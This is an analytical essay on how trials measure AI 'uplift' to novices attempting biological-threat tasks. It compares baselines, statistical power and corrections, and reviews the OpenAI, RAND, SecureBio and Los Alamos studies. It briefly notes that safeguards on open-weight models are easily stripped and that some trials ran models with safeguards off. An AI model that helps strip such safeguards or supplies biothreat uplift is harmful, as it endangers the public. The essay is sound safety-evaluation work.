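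That is a good reason to expect little cheating, but also a reason to expect less effort. Low effort probably hurts people more when they have no model, since a chatbot may still answer a careless question well, while a careless search finds little. Some of the measured uplift could therefore come from participants who had no strong reason to search hard, whereas a real attacker would presumably be more motivated.

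Zhang and colleagues also used two kinds of control. The 47 participants with technical backgrounds worked either with AI or without it, and typically did one task each. The ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy switched between the two conditions from task to task. Switching removes the effect of differences in ability, because the researchers compare each person with themselves. But someone may learn something from a model on one task and use it on the next, when they are supposed to have only the web.

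Using the open web as a control creates another problem when the test is also online. A few participants found the full questions from two public benchmarks on the web. Zhang and colleagues stopped collecting data early for one benchmark and asked participants not to look at the answers to the other. If participants in the control arm find an answer key, the web looks more helpful than it would be in a real project, where there is no answer key to find.

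What researchers give participants at the start can matter just as much. For one of eight sets of tasks, Zhang and colleagues gave every participant the published paper describing the method they needed. This was the only set on which people with AI did no better than people without it, and the researchers suspect the paper was the reason. If the control arm already has the key document, the comparison can't show whether a model helps people find it, which may be a large part of the help a model would give.

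### The internet keeps changing

In all three studies, researchers compared AI with a web from which they had tried to remove AI. Fewer people now use the web that way, and attackers have no reason to. Attackers can also use open-weight models, which anyone can download. In October 2026, Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology at RAND, said that her team had tested several such models and found their capabilities "quite comparable" to those of frontier models. Removing their safeguards was cheap and easy. She stressed that getting information from a model is one small step on a long path to an attack. But if people can already get that information from a free model, a search engine may no longer be the right comparison for a new model.

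A developer could instead compare its model with the web as people now use it, the previous model, or the tools available at some fixed date in the past, and each comparison would measure something different.

#### The web without AI

Keeping AI out of the baseline shows how much help AI gives in total. It also makes trials from different years easier to compare, because ordinary web pages change more slowly than AI models do. A developer needs this kind of comparison to learn whether novices with its model can do things that used to take years of training.

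The web without AI is no longer anyone's real alternative to a new model. If a company withheld its model, people would use another company's model rather than go back to plain links. A trial that uses the web without AI as its baseline will therefore exaggerate how much difference a single release makes. Researchers also cannot remove AI from the web completely, because a firewall can block a chatbot but not every page written with one.

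#### The web as people now use it

A trial that lets the control group use existing AI tools comes closer to showing what would change if a company released its model now. That change is marginal risk in the most literal sense, and this is the natural comparison for deciding whether withholding a model would protect anyone.

A trial's result depends on when it takes place. Two trials a year apart would use different baselines, and so would two people in the same control arm who preferred different tools. A company that owns a search engine might end up comparing its new model with its own earlier one.

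Researchers would also have to decide which public models to count. Guerra said that "many capable actors" could obtain an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. A novice with no technical skills may not be able to. An unrestricted open model therefore belongs in the baseline for a small team with a programmer, but a chatbot that refuses dangerous questions may be more realistic for a lone beginner.

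A more serious objection is that this baseline rises with the danger. Suppose somebody publishes a very helpful model with no safeguards. The measured uplift of every later model falls, because the control arm now has that help too. A company could then report that its new model adds almost nothing, even though more people than ever can get dangerous advice. That finding would be true and a sound basis for judging whether this one release matters, but it would be a bad reason to think that the overall risk is low.

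#### The previous model

Comparing a model with its predecessor is common because it is quick. OpenAI's safety report *GPT-5.4 Thinking* names GPT-5.2 Thinking as the main comparison model. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* states that the model scored higher on three of its four knowledge benchmarks than any model the organisation had tested before. Neither comparison needs a new group of human participants, and both can reveal a sudden jump in ability. If researchers have studied the earlier model thoroughly, a small difference is also some reason to think that their findings apply to the new one.

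A comparison between models is fair only if both have the same tools. On 30 October 2026, OpenAI lowered its published score for GPT-6 Astra on a biology benchmark run by SecureBio from 61.6% to 59.2%, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026). It made the correction because Astra had been able to search the web during the test and the models in the comparison had not. The 2.4-point difference is small, but many differences between one model and the next are also small.

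Even a fair comparison with the previous model leaves out how much help that model already gave. A new model might be the best ever tested and still be harmless. It might also be dangerous without being any better than its predecessor, if the predecessor was already dangerous. The comparison also treats the help the earlier model gives as fixed, although a company can add safeguards to a model that runs on its own computers, or withdraw it.

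### How small increases add up

The biggest problem with comparing each model to the last is that small increases accumulate. Suppose that 100 out of every 1,000 novices can complete some task using the web without AI. A company then releases eight models in a row, and each raises the number who succeed by 10% over the one before:

100 × 1.1⁸ ≈ 214

The number has more than doubled, although no single release looked like a large increase. Suppose also that the AI tools available to everyone are two releases behind the company's newest model, and that the company has promised to add stronger safeguards when a model raises the success rate by 50%. The table shows what the company would find with each baseline.

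| Release | Novices who succeed, out of 1,000 | Increase over the previous model | Increase over public AI tools, two releases behind | Increase over the web without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 121 | 10% | 21% | 21% |
| 3 | 133 | 10% | 21% | 33% |
| 4 | 146 | 10% | 21% | 46% |
| 5 | 161 | 10% | 21% | 61% |
| 6 | 177 | 10% | 21% | 77% |
| 7 | 195 | 10% | 21% | 95% |
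| 8 | 214 | 10% | 21% | 114% |

The fifth release exceeds the limit if the baseline is the web without AI, but no release ever exceeds it if the baseline is the previous model or the public tools. The public tools improve at the same pace as the company's models, so the gap between them never grows beyond 21%. With either the previous model or the public tools as the baseline, the company could keep its promise without ever adding a safeguard.

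The numbers are invented, and real progress is less regular, but the same problem arises whenever the baseline rises with the models and the limit stays the same. It can arise without bad faith, since each of the eight reports would be accurate.

One remedy is to keep the quick comparison with the previous model but add up the increases since the last full trial with human participants. If the company ran a new trial whenever the total passed 30%, the first would happen at the third release, when the total reaches 33%. This only works if someone keeps track of the total and the company measures each small increase accurately enough for the total to be meaningful.

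### A baseline fixed in 2021

The other remedy is to fix the baseline at a particular date. The 15 April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which sets out the company's capability thresholds, does this. A model reaches the "High" threshold in biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful counterfactual help that enables them to create known threats. The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes the baseline for that help as "unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021". OpenAI defines novices here as people with a basic relevant technical background.

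OpenAI probably chose 2021 because it predates ChatGPT, which appeared in November 2022. Anything chatbots have added to people's abilities since then counts towards the threshold, whichever company built them. In the example of the eight releases, this baseline works like the last column of the table. OpenAI's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research uses a different year, comparing the company's researchers with their own performance in 2024.

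A fixed date also helps define what the policy counts as a novel harm. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI treats a capability as relevant only if the harm it could cause meets five criteria, one of which is novelty. If "novel" meant new since the last model, a danger would stop counting as soon as one model had introduced it.

OpenAI may change this wording. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising the framework. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still referred readers to the April 2025 update. A new version could keep 2021, move the date forward or drop it. If OpenAI moved the date to 2025, all the help that models gave by then would count as part of the baseline, and a model rated "High" today might no longer qualify.

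No one can run a trial against the exact tools of 2021. Researchers can keep AI out of the control arm, but they can't easily remove every paper, video and forum post that has appeared since, so the nearest substitute is today's web without AI. It probably contains more useful material than the web of 2021 did, so a trial that uses it would somewhat understate how much a model helps relative to 2021. The phrase "unlimited access" is also hard to apply, because every trial has a time limit. The invented model that only repeats web pages would look very useful after two weeks but useless after ten, and OpenAI's wording doesn't specify which result should count.

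A baseline with a fixed date becomes less useful over time. Eventually almost any new model, even a cheap one much weaker than models people can already download, will be far ahead of the tools of 2021. The threshold then no longer separates the more dangerous models from the less dangerous ones. In the table, the fifth and eighth releases are both over the limit, but a third more people succeed with the eighth. A company that used only this baseline would know that both releases needed safeguards, but not whether the eighth needed stronger ones.

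So the right baseline depends on the decision. The internet as it was on a fixed date, or the web without AI, is better for deciding whether a model needs safeguards, because the total then includes the access that earlier releases added. To find out whether holding back a particular model would make people safer, a company has to compare it with what people can already use. The previous model is the most useful baseline for deciding when to repeat a trial. A company that reports only one of these comparisons should explain why, since a different baseline can usually make the same model look more or less worrying.

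### Help from a human expert

All four baselines leave out help from people who know the subject. Hong and colleagues banned messages, email and forum posts in both arms because they wanted to study novices working without outside help. Zhang and colleagues let experts use any resource except AI and the experts' own colleagues. These rules make the trials easier to interpret, but real people can ask teachers, friends and former classmates. Someone with a knowledgeable accomplice would gain less from a model than these trials suggest.

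On the other hand, a human expert may ask why someone wants to know, refuse to help or call the police. For an attacker who can't find a willing expert, a model could provide help that was never available before. Whether the baseline should include human help therefore depends on the attacker, as it does with open-weight models.

Researchers could learn more by adding a third arm, in which novices have the web and can also exchange messages with an expert. Suppose that 10 in 100 succeed with the web alone, 14 with a model and 40 with an expert. The expert adds 30 successes and the model only 4, so better models could help much more. If only 15 succeed with an expert, the model already provides 4 of the 5 extra successes, and remote advice can't fix most of what holds novices back. Without the expert arm, researchers would measure an uplift of 4 in both cases.

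Zhang and colleagues' comparison with experts does not fill this gap, because their experts answered the questions themselves, with 15 to 30 minutes per question. The comparison shows whether a novice with a model can match an expert's answers, but not how well the same novice would have done with an expert's help.

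## What it takes to detect an increase

Two groups of people given the same task and the same tools would still get slightly different average scores. A trial shows uplift only if the gap between its groups is larger than chance would usually produce, and with few participants chance can produce a large gap. OpenAI's GPT-4 study had about 25 people per group, which may be the main reason none of its differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

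### Three measures of uplift

Suppose a task ends in success or failure. If C is the share of the control arm that succeeds and T is the share of the treatment arm, researchers can express the uplift as:

- difference = T − C
- ratio of success rates = T ÷ C
- odds ratio = [T ÷ (1 − T)] ÷ [C ÷ (1 − C)]

The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a success rate of 50% means odds of 1. When participants get a score rather than pass or fail, researchers can use the difference between the groups' average scores, as OpenAI did.

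| Success rate without and with the model | Difference | Ratio of success rates | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 3% | 2 points | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| 30% and 50% | 20 points | 1.7 | 2.3 |

A rise in the success rate from 30% to 50% is ten times as large as a rise from 1% to 3% when measured by the difference, but smaller when measured by the ratio of success rates or the odds ratio. The difference is more useful for counting people, since among 1,000 novices the first rise means 200 extra successes and the second means 20. The ratio of success rates shows how many times more common the model makes a rare ability. This is useful if the trial's tasks were easier or harder than the real ones, provided the model multiplies success by about the same factor on both.

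People often confuse an odds ratio with a ratio of success rates. The two are close when success is rare, but the odds ratio becomes larger as success becomes common. Zhang and colleagues write that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than novices without it, but the interval they give, 2.63 to 6.87, is for an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, so the ratio of success rates was about 3.4. The uplift is large by either measure, but a reader who multiplied 5% by 4.16 would expect accuracy of 21%.

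*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends using the ratio of the treatment arm's performance to the control arm's as the main measure, because a ratio has no units and can be compared across tasks. If nobody in the control arm succeeds, the ratio is infinite. The paper proposes treating an infinite ratio as a flag that the model has given people a new ability, which calls for the closest scrutiny. In a small trial, this flag would often be wrong. If each of 25 people has a 5% chance of success without the model, there is a 28% chance that none succeeds.

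Ratios also work badly for marks on an arbitrary scale. A rise from 5 to 6 on OpenAI's scale of 1 to 10 is a ratio of 1.2. If OpenAI had numbered the scale from 0 to 9, the same rise would be from 4 to 5, a ratio of 1.25.

### How OpenAI tested the scores

OpenAI compared the arms with t-tests. A t-test divides the difference between two averages by the amount such a difference typically varies by chance. Researchers use the result to calculate a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the model had no effect. By convention, they call a result statistically significant if the p-value is below 5%. OpenAI's tests were one-sided, so only an improvement with GPT-4 could count as significant. This makes an improvement easier to detect, and it suits a tripwire because a tripwire is meant to detect only improvements. OpenAI repeated the analysis with a test that compares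 ranks instead of averages and got the same results.

It ran a separate test for each measure, task and group of participants. OpenAI did not state the total, but five measures, five tasks and two groups would make 50 tests, and the calculations below assume that number. If GPT-4 had no effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be:

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

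*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that in an almost identical case, a study with 12 outcomes and four subgroups, chance alone should produce at least one false finding.

OpenAI addressed this problem with the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. With 50 tests, a p-value has to be below 0.1% to count as significant. This keeps the chance of any false alarm across the study below 5%, but makes each real effect much harder to detect.

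An average can rise when poor answers become mediocre, even if nobody gives a nearly complete one, so OpenAI also used its accuracy cut-off of 8 out of 10. A cut-off of 7 gave similar results, but 9 and 10 were of little use because very few people scored that high, except on the ideation task. GPT-4 had a moderately large effect on the total number of tasks each expert completed at or above the cut-off, but it was still not statistically significant.

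Counting only the people who reach a cut-off of 8 discards information, because a 7 then counts the same as a 2. If scores follow a bell curve and one person in ten reaches the cut-off, the count contains only about a third as much information about a small shift in the average as the scores do. On the formulation task, four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached 8, four times as many as the one of 25 without it. If the same five experts would have reached 8 with or without GPT-4, random assignment would still have put at least four of them in the GPT-4 group about 17% of the time.

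In a footnote, OpenAI added that the difference in total accuracy would have been statistically significant if it had tested only that difference and made no correction. It did not specify whether it meant the experts, the students or both groups together. It is unlikely to have meant the students alone. Their gain of 0.25 could be significant only if their average scores had a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance of a person's score from the mean) of about half a point, which is very small on a 10-point scale.

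A gain can be significant across all tasks combined but not on any single task. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose experts' scores on each of five tasks have a standard deviation of 2 points, and GPT-4 raises the average on every task by 0.88. Each task then has a p-value of about 6%. Averaging each person's five scores cancels out some of the random variation and might reduce the standard deviation to 1.3 points. The same gain of 0.88 would then have a p-value of about 1%.

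### Marcus's objection

Cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in 2024 that OpenAI should not have applied the Bonferroni correction. In his view, the correction is for "fishing expeditions", in which a scientist tries many comparisons without a clear hypothesis and reports the one that looks interesting. He argued that OpenAI had an obvious hypothesis from the start, that a language model makes people more accurate, and that a single test of one hypothesis needs no correction. Marcus thought OpenAI had, probably by accident, done the opposite of p-hacking, the practice of trying many tests until one makes a weak result look significant. Walsh (2024) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that public criticism of the study focused mainly on the correction.

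Marcus also pointed out that on all five tasks, more experts reached the cut-off with GPT-4 than without it. He compared this to tossing five coins and getting five tails, a 1 in 32 chance. The comparison overstates the evidence, because the same 50 experts did all five tasks. If chance put a few of the strongest experts in the treatment arm, they would have raised its results on every task.

The correction has some justification. OpenAI listed five outcome measures and did not single out total accuracy as the main one. Researchers who choose their main outcome after seeing the data can often find one that is statistically significant. OpenAI also wanted to know at which stages a model helps, and anyone who picks out the most striking of many results needs to correct for the number of comparisons. Even so, Bonferroni is severe when the outcomes overlap, as accuracy and completeness probably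 do. In part of their analysis, Zhang and colleagues used a milder method, Benjamini-Hochberg, which limits the expected share of false findings among the significant results rather than the chance of any false finding.

Marcus has the better argument on the overall question. The evidence on whether GPT-4 improves access to threat information isn't weaker just because OpenAI also timed people and asked them how hard the tasks were. Some correction was reasonable for claims about a single task. Marcus proposed a follow-up with more experts and one preregistered test, which researchers commit to before collecting any data. That would remove the disagreement, because nobody could suspect OpenAI of choosing which outcome to test after seeing the data.

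OpenAI had already partly agreed with its critics in its report. It cautioned that standard methods are designed to prevent false positives, but that false negatives could be much worse when evaluating risk.

### What 25 people per arm can reveal

The power of a trial is the probability that it gives a significant result when an effect of a certain size is real. Researchers commonly aim for 80%. For a comparison of two averages, the smallest effect a trial can detect with that power, in standard deviations, is approximately:

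(z for the significance limit + z for the power) × √(2 ÷ people per arm)

The z values come from the bell curve. For a one-sided limit of 5% the value is 1.645, and for 80% power it is 0.842. With 25 people per arm:

(1.645 + 0.842) × √(2 ÷ 25) ≈ 0.70

If OpenAI corrected for 50 comparisons, as assumed here, the limit is 0.1% and its z value is 3.090:

(3.090 + 0.842) × √(2 ÷ 25) ≈ 1.11

An effect of 0.70 standard deviations means that the average person with the model does better than about 76% of people without it, and an effect of 1.11 raises that to about 87%. With the invented standard deviation of 2 points, the GPT-4 study could reliably detect a gain on a single task of at least 1.4 points without the correction, or 2.2 points with it. The experts' average gain was 0.88 points. OpenAI acknowledged that a study of this size could detect only very large effects.

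| People per arm | One test, 80% power | 50 tests, 80% power | One test, 95% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.70 | 1.11 | 0.93 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| 100 | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| 300 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.27 |

The table gives the smallest detectable effect in standard deviations. To halve it, researchers need four times as many participants, which adds to the information hazard. More consistent marking can also lower it, without adding participants. If only 60% of the variation in marks reflects real differences between answers, a trial needs about two-thirds more participants than it would with perfect marking. Gupta and colleagues, who included researchers at Amazon, had experts mark each plan four to six times and averaged the results, which reduces noise in the marks.

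Trials that count successes need even more people when success is rare. Detecting a rise from 30% to 50% with 80% power takes roughly 70 people per arm, but detecting a rise from 1% to 3% takes roughly 600. In Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, so few novices succeeded that the trial had much less power than planned.

Low power also exaggerates the effects that researchers do find. With 25 people per arm and the correction, a difference has to exceed about 0.87 standard deviations to be significant. If the real uplift is a moderate 0.44 standard deviations, a trial this small will usually miss it, and any significant result will be about twice the true size or more.

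### Why "no significant difference" is not "no uplift"

DeepLearning.AI's newsletter covered the study under the headline *GPT-4 Biothreat Risk is Low* and called the added risk negligible, but OpenAI's results could not support that conclusion. With a gain of 0.88 points on one task and the invented standard deviation of 2 points, the 95% confidence interval, which is the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well, runs from about −0.3 to 2.0. The interval includes zero, so the result is not statistically significant, but it also includes a gain of 2 points, which few people would call negligible.

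*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives a method for calculating how much a null result should change someone's mind. The method divides the probability of a null result if the danger is real by its probability if it is not real. A ratio near 1 means the result is almost no evidence either way. Kaur developed the method for tests that count a model's harmful answers, but it also works for trials.

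Suppose the true effect on a task is 0.44 standard deviations. A corrected test with 25 people per arm would miss it about 94% of the time, and would give a null result 99.9% of the time if there were no effect. A null result is therefore about 0.94 times as likely with the effect as without it. Someone who put the chance of uplift this large at 50% before the test would still put it at 48% after a null result. Without the correction, a null result would lower it to about 36%.

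A count of zero also doesn't show that the true rate is zero. If none of 25 novices completes a task, their true success rate could still be as high as 11%, at 95% confidence. Similarly, Kaur reports that if a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts in an automated test, its true rate of harmful answers could still be as high as about 1 in 174.

### Weighing a miss against a false alarm

The usual 5% limit on false positives protects science from false discoveries. A tripwire serves a different purpose. A false alarm leads to unnecessary testing or safeguards, while a miss could leave a dangerous model available to everyone. How much evidence should trigger action depends on how harmful each mistake would be.

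Let p be the probability that the uplift is real and large enough to matter. C_false is the cost of acting when it is not, and C_miss is the cost of failing to act when it is. The expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × C_false, and the expected cost of doing nothing is p × C_miss. A developer should therefore act when:

p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false

which rearranges to:

p > C_false ÷ (C_false + C_miss)

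If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act when p exceeds 1 ÷ 21, or about 5%. This assumes that acting prevents all of the harm. If the safeguards would prevent only half of it, the threshold rises to about 9%.

Doctors use the same reasoning. *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, a paper on evaluating medical tests, gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%, but not if it were lower. His choice implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy.

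The 5% in this rule is the probability that the model provides uplift, which is different from a p-value of 5%. A p-value is calculated by assuming the model has no effect, so it can't be the probability that the model has one. To get that probability, a developer also has to estimate how likely uplift was before the trial.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* applies this view of costs to trial design. It recommends at least 95% power to detect the smallest effect that would be a safety concern. It also recommends lenient corrections and reporting both corrected and uncorrected p-values. The recommended power fits the cost rule well: if the prior probability of uplift of that size is 50%, a null result from a trial with 95% power and a 5% false-alarm rate lowers it to 5%, almost exactly the limit at a cost ratio of 1 to 20. For an effect of 0.44 standard deviations, such a trial needs about 110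 people per arm.

Gupta and colleagues chose a rule that guards mainly against false alarms. They find material uplift only if a measure improves by at least a tenth of its range and the improvement is statistically significant at the 5% level with a Bonferroni correction. The measure must meet both conditions in two comparisons, one between people who wrote a plan with the model and people who wrote one without it, and one between the same people's plans before and after they revised them with the model. If each comparison had an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, and the two were independent, both would detect it only 64% of the time.

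In at least one of the four types of weapon studied, the comparisons showed both a significant increase and a significant decrease. Under the study's rule, that increase would not count as material uplift. The rule gives confidence that any reported uplift is more than noise, as intended, but it also makes the finding of no material uplift in biology weaker evidence of safety than it would be under a more sensitive rule. Amazon did add safeguards where results approached the threshold, which partly offsets the rule's strictness.

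### Other ways to read a trial

A Bayesian analysis gives the probability needed to apply the cost rule. Researchers start with a prior, which states how likely different effects seemed before the trial, and update it with the data. They often report the result as a credible interval, a range that contains the true effect with a stated probability, given the prior. Hong and colleagues used this approach to combine the results of their laboratory tasks.

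The table below applies it to the experts' total accuracy, with a gain of 0.88 and the invented standard deviation of 1.3 points. One column uses a prior under which all effects are equally likely. The other uses a sceptical prior, under which the effect is probably within half a point of zero.

| Gain in accuracy | Probability, all effects equally likely beforehand | Probability, sceptical prior |
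|---|---|---|
| More than 0 | 99% | 97% |
| More than 0.5 | 85% | 59% |
| More than 1 | 37% | 7% |
| More than 1.5 | 5% | under 1% |

With a limit of 5%, a developer who thought a gain of 1 point mattered would act under either prior. If only a gain of 2 points mattered, the developer would not act under either prior. The decision here depends less on the prior than on how large a gain counts as dangerous, which OpenAI said it did not know.

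Another approach is to require the developer to show that a large effect is absent. The developer chooses a limit in advance, such as 1 point, and concludes that the uplift is smaller only if the upper end of the confidence interval is below that limit. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends a two-sided version, called equivalence testing, in place of claims of "no significant difference", but a tripwire needs only the test against the upper limit. In the example, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit is about 1.5 points, so the trial would exclude a gain of 2 points but not a gain of 1.

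With this approach, a small sample makes it harder for a model to pass, not easier as in an ordinary significance test, so the developer has a reason to run a larger trial. The drawback is that clearing a model with a small, harmless uplift takes a much larger trial than clearing one with none. Excluding an effect of 0.5 standard deviations with 80% power takes about 50 people per arm if the true effect is zero, but about 200 if it is 0.25.

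Researchers can also pool several studies. Four trials, each with 25 people per arm, could together detect an effect of 0.35 standard deviations, compared with 0.70 for one trial alone, if they all measured the same thing. Studies so far mostly haven't. OpenAI noted that its study differed from RAND's in the model, the marking, the length of the tasks and the use of individuals instead of teams. RAND's study also had only 15 teams, according to Gupta and colleagues, so its null result is weak evidence too. Pooling works better when it combines tasks within one trial, and OpenAI's total accuracy is a simple example. Pooling studies from different years also risks hiding an increase in new models among results from old ones.

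*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study too small to give significant results, argues that researchers should concentrate on how uplift happens. By watching people work, they can see where a model's advice gets someone past an obstacle and where it misleads them. Even a few participants can reveal an unexpected kind of help, which can guide the design of safeguards. A small study can't show how common that help is, so it complements a large trial but doesn't replace one.

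### A rule that fires for every model

With 25 people per arm, no model would ever pass if the developer acted at a probability of 5%. In the invented example, an uplift of 0.88 points that was 50% likely before the trial would still be about 19% likely after a null result on total accuracy. The developer would have to act whatever the trial found, so there would be no reason to run it. People would also learn to ignore a warning that every model triggered.

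The developer has to define real uplift as an effect above a stated size, because almost any useful tool helps somebody a little and no trial can exclude a tiny effect. With that threshold and a large enough trial, a model that gives little help can pass.

The developer can also set a different probability threshold for each response. A false alarm does little harm if the response is another test, so acting on a 5% probability of an increase may be sensible. Delaying a useful model does far more harm. If missing a real increase were only twice as harmful as an unnecessary delay, the developer should delay the model only when the probability exceeded one third.

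Suppose that 10 out of 100 models give real uplift. A sensitive first test catches 95% of those 10 and raises a false alarm for 30% of the other 90, so it flags about 37 models. The developer must then run a larger trial on each of those 37, with 95% power and a 5% false-alarm rate. If the errors in the two tests are independent, the tests together catch about 9 of the 10 models with real uplift, miss one, and wrongly flag about 1 of the other 90. If nearly every model were still flagged after trials like these, the most likely explanation would be that the models really do help.

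This reply works less well the worse a miss is assumed to be. A catastrophe could plausibly be thousands of times as bad as a delay, and the limit would then be so low that no affordable trial could get below it. Kaur calculates how many prompts an automated test needs, with no harmful answers, to distinguish a given harm rate from half that rate. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm and the two rates start out equally likely, the test needs 915 prompts for a harm rate of 1 in 100 and about 92,000 for a rate of 1 in 10,000. For the rarest harms, Kaur argues, developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and find other kinds of evidence.

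## From finding information to doing the work

Researchers have measured uplift in three kinds of work: writing plans, solving biology problems at a computer and doing experiments in a laboratory. Each is closer than the last to what an attacker would have to do, but slower and more expensive to test. In the main public studies, models made no detectable difference to the plans, a large difference at the computer and a small, uncertain difference in the laboratory. The planning study used models from 2023 and the other two used models from 2025, so the results may differ because of the models as well as the kind of work.

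### Written plans

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), the RAND study that preceded OpenAI's, asked teams of three researchers to act as attackers and write a plan for a biological attack. Its four scenarios involved attackers ranging from a doomsday cult to a private military company, each with its own aims and resources. Of the three teams assigned to each scenario, one could use only the internet, and the other two could each also use one of two language models, which RAND did not name.

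The twelve teams had seven weeks, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on the plan, whereas participants in the GPT-4 study had a single five-hour session. The teams also had to fit all the parts of an attack together, which OpenAI's five unrelated tasks could not test.

Eight experts marked the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). Four of them judged whether the biology would work, and the other four judged whether the attackers could carry out the operation. They marked each plan alone, met for two days to discuss their disagreements, and then gave final marks. RAND combined the two kinds of mark with a geometric mean:

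viability = √(biological feasibility × operational feasibility)

One team scored 1.25 for biology and 4.50 for operations, so its viability, the geometric mean of the two, was √(1.25 × 4.50) ≈ 2.37. An ordinary average would have been 2.88. The lower score is more appropriate because an attack fails if either half of the plan fails.

Teams with a model scored 3.30 on average, and internet-only teams scored 3.52. The 0.22-point difference had a p-value of 0.64, so it could easily be chance. Teams with one of the models did slightly better than the internet-only teams, and teams with the other did somewhat worse, but neither difference was statistically significant. No plan reached 7, the lowest score that counted as satisfactory.

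This null result is weak because only four teams worked without a model. The reported figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2 points worse with a model to 0.8 points better. A gain of 0.8 points would be a tenth of the scale's range, about the same share as the experts' accuracy gain in the GPT-4 study. The two results are therefore compatible, even though the average fell in one study and rose in the other.

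RAND also ran three extra teams, all with access to a model, and their scores depended heavily on who was in them. Two teams had operational experience but knew little about biology or language models, and their plans ranked last and third from last of the fifteen. The third team was highly skilled with language models but had no background in biology or operations, and it got the highest score, 5.24. That score is probably too high, because only four experts marked the plan and they skipped the discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. The team's chat logs also suggested that it succeeded because its members had read the academic literature carefully, rather than because of their skill with models.

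Refusals explain part of the result. One model declined so many detailed questions that its teams went back to a search engine. The other answered more readily, but its teams had to check its answers, and one team thought the checking might cancel out the benefit. A member of another team said the model saved time but offered nothing that wasn't already in the literature. Because these models could refuse, the study measured what people could get from restricted models in 2023, whereas the expert half of the GPT-4 study used a version with its safeguards off.

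Walsh reports that when RAND published the study, it concluded that language models "do not increase the risk" of a biological attack by a non-state actor. Mouton and colleagues were more careful in the report's summary, writing that planning such an attack was beyond the models they tested and that they had not measured how far beyond.

### Problems at a computer

By 2025, models helped novices answer questions about laboratory work much more accurately. In the study by Scale AI and SecureBio, Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices eight sets of tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The treatment group could use several leading models and compare their answers. Access to models raised overall accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, which the study reported as an odds ratio of 4.16.

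| Task set | Novices, internet only | Novices with models | Experts, internet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving problems in virology experiments | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Practical work with human pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| One programming task | 16.7% | 77.8% | not compared |
| Long virology design task | 58.2% | 53.4% | not compared |

The long design task is the one for which every participant received the key scientific paper. Zhang and colleagues had expert scores for four of the eight sets, and novices with models outscored the experts on three of them. On the fourth, which covered molecular biology methods, the experts scored 32.5% and the novices 25.3%.

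Novices could spend up to an hour and a half on a question, while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes, so the extra time could explain some of the lead that novices with models had. But time alone didn't help much, since novices without models had the same limit and still scored far below the experts in virology.

The scoring makes the gap look larger than the underlying difference in knowledge. On three of the task sets, each question listed several statements, and a participant had to pick out all the correct ones to score. Suppose that a question has five statements, and that a model raises a novice's chance of judging each one correctly from 60% to 75%. The chance of getting the whole question right is then:

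- without the model: 0.6⁵ ≈ 8%
- with the model: 0.75⁵ ≈ 24%

A modest improvement on each statement triples the score, so novices who score four times as high do not necessarily know four times as much. Novices with models also did better when Zhang and colleagues gave partial credit, so the uplift is not just an artifact of all-or-nothing scoring. That scoring may also be realistic for laboratory work, where one wrong step can ruin an experiment.

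The small number of participants is a more serious limitation. Ten people without technical backgrounds answered all the questions in six of the eight sets. Usually only two people attempted each question, and the order in which they switched between conditions was not random. About 15 people did each of the longer tasks, with seven or eight in each arm. Some participants had also tested language models before, which probably made them better at using one than most novices. Chance is unlikely to explain such a large and consistent difference, but ten people are a poor basis for estimating how much other novices would gain.

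Participants were also often wrong when they felt certain. Novices who reported 100% confidence scored about 45% on average with models and about 35% without them. The models improved their judgement somewhat, but a novice who used one and acted on every answer they felt certain about would still be wrong about half the time.

Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants with models gave no indication of difficulty getting past the safeguards. That figure comes from an automated reading of participants' written comments, so it counts everyone who did not mention a problem, including some who may not have tested the safeguards. They also conclude that models may be lowering the barrier formed by expertise and practical laboratory skill. The results support the claim about expertise much better than the claim about laboratory skill, since nobody in the study did any laboratory work.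 Zhang and colleagues call the effect in a physical laboratory an urgent open question.

### Work in a laboratory

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a small pilot that Los Alamos National Laboratory ran to find out whether uplift could be measured in hands-on laboratory work. Ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory attempted a three-day genetic engineering task with harmless bacteria. Five could use OpenAI's o1 model and the web, and the other five could use only the web. Three of the five with the model finished on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If the same four people would have succeeded either way, random assignment would still have put at least three of them in the group with the model about 26% of the time. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, so the success rates are higher than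 they would be for people working alone.

The researchers' observations were the more useful part of the pilot. In an early version of the trial, a model that could see and speak kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. The later model avoided this mistake, but its long answers slowed people down.

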